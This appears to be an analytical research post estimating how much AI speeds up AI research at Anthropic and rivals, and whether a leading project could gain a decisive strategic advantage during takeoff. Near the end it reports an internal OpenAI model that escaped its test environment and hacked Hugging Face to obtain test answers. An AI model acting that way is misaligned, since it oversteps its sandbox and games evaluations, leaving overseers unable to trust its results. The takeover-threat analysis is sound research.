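where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked. If code output rises eightfold and AI doesn't help with anything else, research output per person rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

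This formula fixes in advance how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and writing. Kwa therefore tries a more general formula in which this depends on a parameter, σ. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, but when σ is high, code can easily replace it. The previous formula is the case where σ is 1.

| σ | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
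|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.1 times |

The last column hardly changes. If extra code is of little use, researchers move their time elsewhere, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for output still to rise eightfold. If extra code is very useful, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speed-up is enough. (It is partly a coincidence that these effects cancel so neatly. They do so when output rises by a factor of about 7.4, and 8 happens to be close.)

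The estimate is much more sensitive to β. The simple formula gives 2.8 if researchers used to spend half their time coding, 1.9 if they spent 30%, and 3.5 if they spent 60%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about β and keeps it at one half for simplicity.

AI may also speed up routine code more than important code, where a mistake would have serious consequences. Suppose researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, and AI now speeds up the routine code 23-fold and the important code 2.8-fold. Research output per person then rises 2.5 times. Kwa gets between 2.3 and 2.7 across the splits that seem plausible.

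The most serious problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the gain per person to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two, because of when the increase happened. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. The newer models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors, so most of the later growth must have another cause.

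A reader of Kwa's post described a different problem. Their company can now test more product ideas, and more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before. If Anthropic's researchers are in the same position, they could be producing a lot of sound, concise code but only slightly more research.

Kwa's central estimate is still about 2.5. It could be too low because it leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or analysis. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple formula would give 3.2 instead of 2.8. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

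### From one researcher to the whole company

To allow for the computing power that research also needs, Kwa borrows a rough rule from Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to researchers' speed to the power of 0.55, multiplied by computing power to the power of 0.45. With computing power held fixed, the various estimates convert like this:

| Speed-up per person | Basis | Speed-up of the company's research |
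|---|---|---|
| 2 | METR's survey, March 2026 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.7 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | 2.1 |
| 12 | Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 3.9 |

AI would have to make each researcher about 3.5 times as fast to double the company's pace. So Kwa's estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement, in its April 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall progress.

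The exponents are guesses, but some such conversion is necessary. People often quote a productivity figure for individuals as if it were the company's pace of research. A quick check is whether the company's models have improved by a similar factor. If Anthropic's research went 12 times as fast, the company would make as much progress each month as it used to make in a year.

### The share of research that AI leads

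Anthropic's finding that Claude leads 26% of its research and development is closer to the evidence needed to support the runaway claim, because it describes who does the work. But it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

The total speed-up depends much more on the work that people lead with close help from AI, which makes up roughly another 64%. If AI doubles the speed of that work, does the 26% instantly and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged, the total speed-up is 2.4 times. If AI makes the assisted work only 1.2 times as fast, the total is 1.6 times. Anthropic could therefore report the same 26% with quite different total speed-ups.

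The share is more useful for judging how close a company is to full automation. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the earlier ones, which seems doubtful because companies presumably hand over the easiest tasks first.

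### Randomized trials of AI assistance

A randomized trial avoids most of the problems with surveys because it assigns AI use at random. In METR's first trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in early 2025. They worked on large open-source projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and they mostly used it through a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

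The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large time savings. The models are far out of date, but the result is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, because the developers were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

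When METR (2026) repeated the exercise with tools from late 2025, the results mostly pointed the other way:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast, but the interval for that group runs from a slight slowdown to working 1.6 times as fast.

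The later trial probably understates the effect of AI, because developers had become unwilling to work without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the rest. If the developer leaves those five out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, the trial will find no effect, even though AI would cut the total from ten hours to seven and a half. METR thinks AI probably sped up open-source developers by late 2025, but can't say by how much.

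This kind of trial is unlikely to give an answer for a frontier lab, where hardly anyone writes code by hand any more. It also measures how long individual tasks take, and a company could finish those faster without producing better models any sooner.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about a company's pace is how quickly its models improve. Outsiders usually see only the models a company releases, and they can't easily tell how much of each gain comes from extra computing power. METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to overcome both problems.

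According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. They relied only on these sources and didn't ask to try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

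METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). AECI is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The earlier estimate in Anthropic's documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released.

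The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. To combine easy and hard benchmarks, METR also has to assume how difficulty is distributed across the benchmarks' tasks. For example, if the hardest tasks are harder than they look, the latest models have improved more than they seem to have. Other assumptions give anything from 1.1 times, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

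METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This changed many people's minds. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

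METR says the estimate may be too high because the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR says it may also be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. This is one of the less certain findings, because METR changed its view of the possible obstacles several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

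The main reason not to treat the investigation as settled is that most of METR's best evidence is redacted. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to speed up. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers might not agree on a number even if they could see the evidence.

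### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A doubled pace supports the runaway claim only if AI caused the doubling. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which rules out one alternative explanation. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that more hiring, better data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that they don't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

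Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the company's speed-up comes from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Kwa's method offers a rough check. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate, converted to the pace of a company, is also about 1.7. The close match is partly luck, because Kwa used data from the spring and METR's figure describes October. Both estimates also come from people at the same organization. But they start from different evidence, and it would be worrying if one implied 1.1 and the other 4.

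The timing fits less well. Putting each quarter's code output through Kwa's simple formula, and then through Greenblatt's conversion, gives the speed-up that AI coding should have produced:

| Quarter | Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Implied speed-up of the company's research |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.3 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 times | 1.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 8 times | 1.8 |

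AI coding alone would have sped up progress gradually over those months, but in METR's main estimate the trend became nearly twice as steep from October 2025. Either something else contributed at the beginning, or the change was less sudden than the fitted lines suggest. METR also thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

### Anthropic compared with other developers

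METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The 1.4 figure matters most for the many-systems claim, because a company can double its own pace but gain much less on its rivals.

An invented example shows how the two figures can differ. Suppose the index used to rise by 8 points a year at Anthropic and by 11 points a year at the industry's frontier. Anthropic now leads the industry, and its index rises by 15 points a year. Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, but progress at the frontier is only 1.4 times as fast. Part of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with the frontier's faster pace.

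METR offers two possible explanations for the real gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores a poor standard of comparison. It isn't clear from the public evidence which explanation is right. 1.4 seems the safer estimate of the field's pace, but 1.9 measures the change inside Anthropic more directly.

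Nobody has published a comparable investigation of OpenAI or Google. If they have sped up as much as Anthropic, the followers' research is getting faster too, as the many-systems claim requires. If only Anthropic has doubled its pace, it may be opening a gap that the public can't see, because its strongest models are unreleased.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic has committed itself to acting on this kind of measurement. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's safety policy of July 2026 sets a threshold with two conditions:

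- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to run twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

By the time Anthropic reaches "two years of progress in one," it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

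Anthropic's position has moved steadily towards the threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. It was less confident than before that the speed-up was below 2, because its models were beginning to reach the maximum scores on the tests it relied on. In a private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

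KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in an early November filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hasn't seen the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

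On METR's numbers, the threshold has probably been crossed, but the index's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the multiplier could still be below 2. METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. If Anthropic had an earlier period of faster progress, that period would be the policy's baseline, and the multiplier would be lower. If AI was already helping a lot by 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and the multiplier should be higher. The word "expects" in the policy makes the condition easier to meet, because Anthropic could cross the threshold on a forecast, before its measured pace had doubled.

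### A single step or a feedback loop

Even if a company reliably measures a multiplier of 2, the gain could be a one-time doubling or the first of several, and the two cases would look the same after the first year. If AI assistance doubled the pace once and it then stayed constant, the company would make six years' worth of progress at its old pace in three years. If each year's better models doubled the pace again, the multipliers would be 2, 4 and 8, and the company would make 14 years' worth in the same three years.

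METR sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further, because it found no strongly diminishing returns. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But that extends a trend a long way from about a year of data, and the previous estimates of *r* are quite compatible with a boost that levels off. It should soon be easier to tell which is happening. If the multiplier is still about 2 in late 2027, even though AI leads far more of the research, then AI's help is probably running into some limit, such as the supply of chips for experiments.

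### False accelerations

An unusually large training run can look like a faster trend. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year, and one big run adds another 8 points at once. Six months later the index is up 13 points, which is 2.6 times the usual gain. That multiplier falls to 1.8 after a year and 1.3 after three, whereas it would not fall if the pace had really changed. Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend, and someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have attributed this to one large run. The later unreleased models are evidence against that explanation because they stayed on the steeper line, though they cover only a few months.

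Noise can have the same effect. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months before. Many people took this as a sign of acceleration. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. If time horizons had kept doubling every 131 days, Opus 4.6 would have had a time horizon of about eight hours, which is within that interval.

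Finally, a total can grow faster and faster even when each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased. Capabilities can likewise seem to accelerate when a faster-improving developer takes the lead, so it is worth checking each developer's trend separately before concluding that the whole field has sped up.

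## Comparing the leader's head start with the length of takeoff

A company can double its pace of research, as METR thinks Anthropic roughly has, and its rivals might still catch up. Whether they do also depends on how far behind they started and how much time they have before the leader's takeoff ends.

### Bostrom's test

In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could dictate the future. It would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world if it chose to. Bostrom's test compares the length of takeoff with the usual gap between a leading project and the next one. The leader would finish takeoff before the next project starts if takeoff is shorter than the gap, but several projects would be in takeoff at once if it is longer. In *Superintelligence 7*, the reading group's notes on the chapter, Katja Grace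 (2014) reports that the gap was a few months to a few years in some historical technology races. If takeoff lasts about that long, the test gives no clear answer until somebody measures the actual gap.

Even then, a rival that starts in time may end up far behind. Bostrom noted that if takeoff accelerates, a project just behind the leader can still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. The simple model of software feedback shows how large this effect could be. Suppose two projects share nothing and follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and each takes six months to double its software efficiency for the first time. The table shows where they stand when the leader completes its tenth doubling.

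| *r* | Time the leader needs for ten doublings | Leader's software efficiency relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 years | 1.02 times |
| 1 | 5 years | 1.4 times |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 1.7 years | 32 times |

In every row takeoff lasts much longer than the lead, so the test correctly predicts that the leader will have a rival. But at *r* = 2 the rival is 32 times less efficient than the leader. It will take three months to reach the leader's current level, so the outcome depends on what the leader can do to the rival in that time.

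Grace adds that as long as most of the leader's improvement comes from the outside world and not from its own AI, the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast, which makes it hard for the leader to pull ahead early.

Members of the reading group also disagreed about how much a rival gains by watching the leader closely. Bostrom thought a project might still need months to change its approach. One reader objected that anyone with access to the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology had lost, and that the code might be specific to the leader's computers.

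### How much superiority would be decisive

In a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano pointed out that new technologies usually spread, and that larger groups normally overtake the small groups that invent them. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

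The required jump has shrunk since 2014 because the teams are bigger. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 was about $50 billion, so a 200-fold jump would bring it to the same total. That jump is still large, but it is fewer than eight doublings.

One reader thought even Christiano's original requirement was too strong, since a project might only need to overpower the armies of the major countries, or could steal what others produce. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold jump would leave the billion-dollar team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with plundering everyone else.

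A military advantage might not have to be so large. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, compares a lead of one to three years on superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000, although the difference in technology was far from godlike. This is good evidence that a moderate lead can decide a war, but weaker evidence about dominating the world, since Iraq was one country, without nuclear weapons, fighting a large alliance.

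### Kokotajlo's case for a decisive lead in a gradual takeoff

Many people think a gradual takeoff rules out a decisive strategic advantage, because other projects will always be close behind and can unite against the leader. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disagreed. For the sake of argument, Kokotajlo (who later worked on the AI 2027 scenario) accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more. The argument goes:

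1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance against the entire world of 1910.
2. If progress goes 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it fit into 0.3 to 3 years. A lead of that length should therefore be enough.
3. Leaks and spying won't speed up as much as research does, so a project can keep its ideas to itself for that long. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.
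4. The leader won't have to sell its ideas to survive, because investors, parent companies or governments can support it for years. DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year at the time.

Kokotajlo used a toy model to argue that a project can extend its lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard its discoveries, and can use its own hoard and everything public. The project with the biggest hoard has the most ideas available, even if the others discover more in total. Its advantage over the second-best project grows because both have the same public ideas and the leader adds to its hoard slightly faster.

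England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought a single company would leak much less than an entire economy.

The historical step seems weaker than the rest. Kokotajlo, who isn't a historian, relied mainly on how quickly warships and aircraft became obsolete, but conquering the world of 1910 would also have taken fuel, spare parts and enough soldiers to occupy it. Some of the arithmetic also overstates the lead. In one scenario, a six-month lead is treated as equal to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the pace of that period, it would equal only 5 to 50 years.

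### The mistake Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo realized a few months later that the argument had a more serious flaw, and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage). The original post had confused two ways of measuring a lead:

- The clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now.
- The progress lead is the gap in accumulated advances, whatever time it takes to close.

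A project that starts three years ahead has hoarded as many ideas as it takes three years to produce at the old pace. If everyone then innovates ten times as fast, the follower can produce that many ideas in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need ten times as many hoarded ideas as it started with.

In Kokotajlo's revised toy model, each project's speed is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If all projects hoard their ideas, the follower repeats the leader's history after a fixed delay. Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind.

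If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, then in the comparison with cars, most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars. As an invented example, suppose two projects each gain ten ideas a year, nine of them public, and the leader is ten ideas, or one year, ahead. Then all research speeds up tenfold. Over the next year, both projects gain 90 public ideas, while the follower makes ten discoveries of its own and the leader, with slightly more to build on, makes eleven. The leader is now eleven ideas ahead, but the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the lead has shrunk from a year to about 40 days.

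In Kokotajlo's corrected view, if the leader produces only a small part of the progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. Some advantages could help the leader keep its lead. A project known to be in front attracts talent and money, more users may bring more data, and big companies can lobby for rules that hold back competitors.

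A commenter asked whether the ability to take over depends on the progress lead rather than the clock-time lead, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. If so, the shrinking clock-time lead would matter less, but the original argument would still fail. A project that began with three years' worth of extra ideas would have about three years' worth after a shared speed-up, and step 1 requires 30 years' worth.

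Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier accelerations, because leaks and spying depend on people and probably won't speed up as much as the technology. One corporation might also do an unusually large share of the work. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. If so, the number of projects matters less than how the research is divided among them.

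### A rival six months behind

An initial gap can shrink, stay the same or grow, depending on who speeds up and when. Suppose a rival is six months behind at the normal pace. The table measures progress in months of work at that pace.

| What happens | Progress lead | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody speeds up | 6 months' worth | 6 months |
| Shared advances make both ten times as fast | 6 months' worth | 18 days |
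| Both double their pace, but the rival does so six months after the leader | 12 months' worth | 6 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace, and a year passes | 18 months' worth | 18 months |

If advances are shared, the rival reaches the leader's present position in about 18 days. The rival doesn't overtake the leader, which has advanced further by then, but it is never more than 18 days behind.

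When the rival doubles its pace six months after the leader does, the leader does 12 months' worth of work in those six months and the rival does six. The leader's progress lead therefore doubles to 12 months' worth of work. The rival is then also working at twice the normal pace, so it can do that much work in six months.

If only the leader doubles its pace, it does 24 months' worth of work in a year and the rival does 12. Adding the initial six-month head start, the leader is then 18 months ahead, measured at the normal pace, which is still the rival's pace.

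Which of these is realistic depends on where the speed-up comes from. A published method, or an AI tool that anyone can rent, speeds up everybody at about the same time. If each project speeds up when its own AI reaches a certain level, the rival speeds up later than the leader. A model that its developer keeps for internal use speeds up only that developer.

In practice, rivals would probably speed up too, but by less than the leader. METR estimated a speedup of 1.9 times for Anthropic and 1.4 times when it included all developers. If a leader worked at 1.9 times the normal pace and a rival six months behind worked at 1.4 times, then after a year the rival would need about eight and a half months to reach the point the leader had reached by then. This is a noticeable increase from six months, but much smaller than the increase to 18 months.

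### Leads between public models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the easiest followers to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

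These figures change even when nobody makes progress. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears. Earlier open-weight models show no clear trend in the lag at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

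The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months for general ability in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. That estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compares the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had looked at slightly older models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

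Public benchmarks may understate how far followers are behind the leader. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to a public benchmark, or train on its questions by accident. Private benchmarks are therefore probably a better guide to whether a follower could do the leader's research.

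The top closed developers are much closer together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 with a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The leader had changed before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that Fable leads only at its maximum setting, and that the leading models tie at 62 at the more reasonable setting below it. Because Fable's lead disappears at that lower setting, it probably amounts to weeks rather than many months, though nobody can convert three index points into time with much confidence.

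### Why a lag in the past can mislead

Most of these estimates measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, whereas the clock-time lead is how long the follower will need to get to where the leader is now. The two are equal if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did, but they can differ greatly if the leader or the follower has sped up.

In the example where only the leader doubles its pace, the leader passed the rival's present position nine months ago. A chart like Raschka's would therefore show a lag of nine months, but the rival needs 18 months to reach the leader's present position. Just after both developers speed up tenfold, the chart would instead overstate the lag. It would still show six months, but the rival would need only 18 days.

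Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. The length of task that closed models could handle had been doubling every 5.5 months, so open models were where closed models had been about 4.4 months earlier. But the length for open models was doubling every 3.9 months, and if that continued, they would reach the closed models' present level in only about 3.1 months.

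A backward-looking lag also doesn't measure how far ahead the leader has moved. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how much earlier a closed model had scored 51, not how long GLM's developer would take to gain another nine points.

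### What unreleased models hide

Raschka warns that labs may have reached their scores earlier with private models. This matters for takeoff because those models may already be speeding up the labs' research.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so they could fix their software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities arrived about five months later. They work with Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer. The five months start at the announcement, so the real lead also includes the time Anthropic had been using the model before then. OpenAI has likewise limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers, according to PYMNTS.

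Other models never reach customers. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 1* describes an internal OpenAI research model that broke out of a test environment and hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to get the answers to its test. OpenAI permanently deactivated the model. Without that incident, outsiders might not have learned the model existed, and no chart of public scores would have included it.

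The hidden part of a lead can be estimated if one knows how long each developer waits before release:

research lead = lead in release dates + leader's waiting time − follower's waiting time

Suppose a leader released a model three months before a rival released one that matched it. If the leader had kept its model for five months before release and the rival had kept its own for one, the leader was seven months ahead in research. If instead the leader waited one month and the rival five, the rival had its model a month before the leader did. METR's three unreleased Anthropic models suggest that these waits can be significant, but without similar information about OpenAI and Google, outsiders can't tell which of the three companies leads in research.

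Developers could reveal more without releasing their models. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has shared the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A base model is one that hasn't yet been trained further to make it a useful assistant. If every leading developer published this figure on comparable text, outsiders could follow some of the research directly. They would still miss the gains from later training, which now account for a large part of models' capabilities.

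Secrecy can also create a lead. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) observed that openness reduces the gap between the leading developer and the rest. One drawback he considered is that sharing source code and scientific results could tighten the race around the time advanced AI arrives. Developers in a tight race might then have to forgo safety measures that slow them down.

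### Present leads against possible takeoffs

In the earlier estimates of takeoff, five doublings of software efficiency take about 1.5 months if automation makes progress 20 times as fast and *r* is 1.2. They take 15 months if no doubling can take less than three months. The next table shows how much more efficient the leader's software is than a rival's when the leader completes those five doublings, if the rival follows the same path after a delay.

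| Rival's clock-time lag | Takeoff of 1.5 months | Takeoff of 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | At least 32 times | 2 times |
| 7 months | At least 32 times | 5 times |

The three-month and seven-month rows roughly match the lag of the best open-weight models in general ability and in cybersecurity, respectively. In the short takeoff, the leader finishes before a rival with either lag starts, but in the long one, even a rival seven months behind starts before the leader is halfway through.

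A lag of one month is a reasonable guess for a top closed developer if its unreleased models are about as good as its rivals'. With that lag, both takeoffs overlap, so by Bostrom's test several projects would be under way at once. But a 12-fold advantage is very different from a 1.3-fold one, and projects separated by the larger gap could hardly be said to have comparable power. The length of takeoff therefore matters at least as much as the current ranking of developers, and it is much less certain.

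### When an economic lead lasts

A leader might also win slowly. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes lasting economic dominance. AGI here means AI that can fully replace human labour.

The model has two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use, and computing hardware. Some versions also track a gap in capital. The gaps affect one another because better AI leads to wider use, which teaches companies how to improve the AI and raises income that pays for more hardware. Other forces narrow the gaps, such as the spread of technology from leader to follower and delays in putting new capital to work.

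Sytsma examines four versions of the model, depending on whether investment adjusts quickly or slowly and whether a shortage of hardware limits the use of AI. Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so Sytsma runs thousands of simulations with values from wide ranges. The results fall into two patterns. In one, the forces that make the economies converge shrink the early lead. In the other, the feedback passes a critical strength and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance.

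A much simpler model with one gap shows why there is a threshold. Suppose the leader starts 10% ahead. Each year, feedback adds 30% of the gap at the start of that year, and the spread of technology removes 40% of it. The gap then shrinks by a tenth each year and is about 3.5% after ten years. If feedback adds 40% and the spread of technology removes 30%, the gap grows by a tenth each year and reaches about 26% after ten years. Small differences in the strength of the feedback can therefore decide whether the lead lasts, though in this example the gap changes only gradually in the first few years.

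In Sytsma's results, an intelligence explosion is enough to produce lasting dominance, but learning from wide use or reinvesting profits in hardware can also produce it. This limits Bostrom's test, because a leader whose takeoff lasts longer than its head start could still pull away over the following years.

The follower does best if it acts early. Suppose the follower in the simple example can make the gap shrink by 5% a year. If it starts at once, the gap never exceeds 10%, but if it waits ten years, it will need about 19 more to bring the gap back down to 10%. Sytsma found that the follower can delay or prevent dominance that comes from wide use or reinvestment, but can usually do little about an intelligence explosion once it is under way. So a government would need to know which kind of feedback is active, as well as who has the best model.

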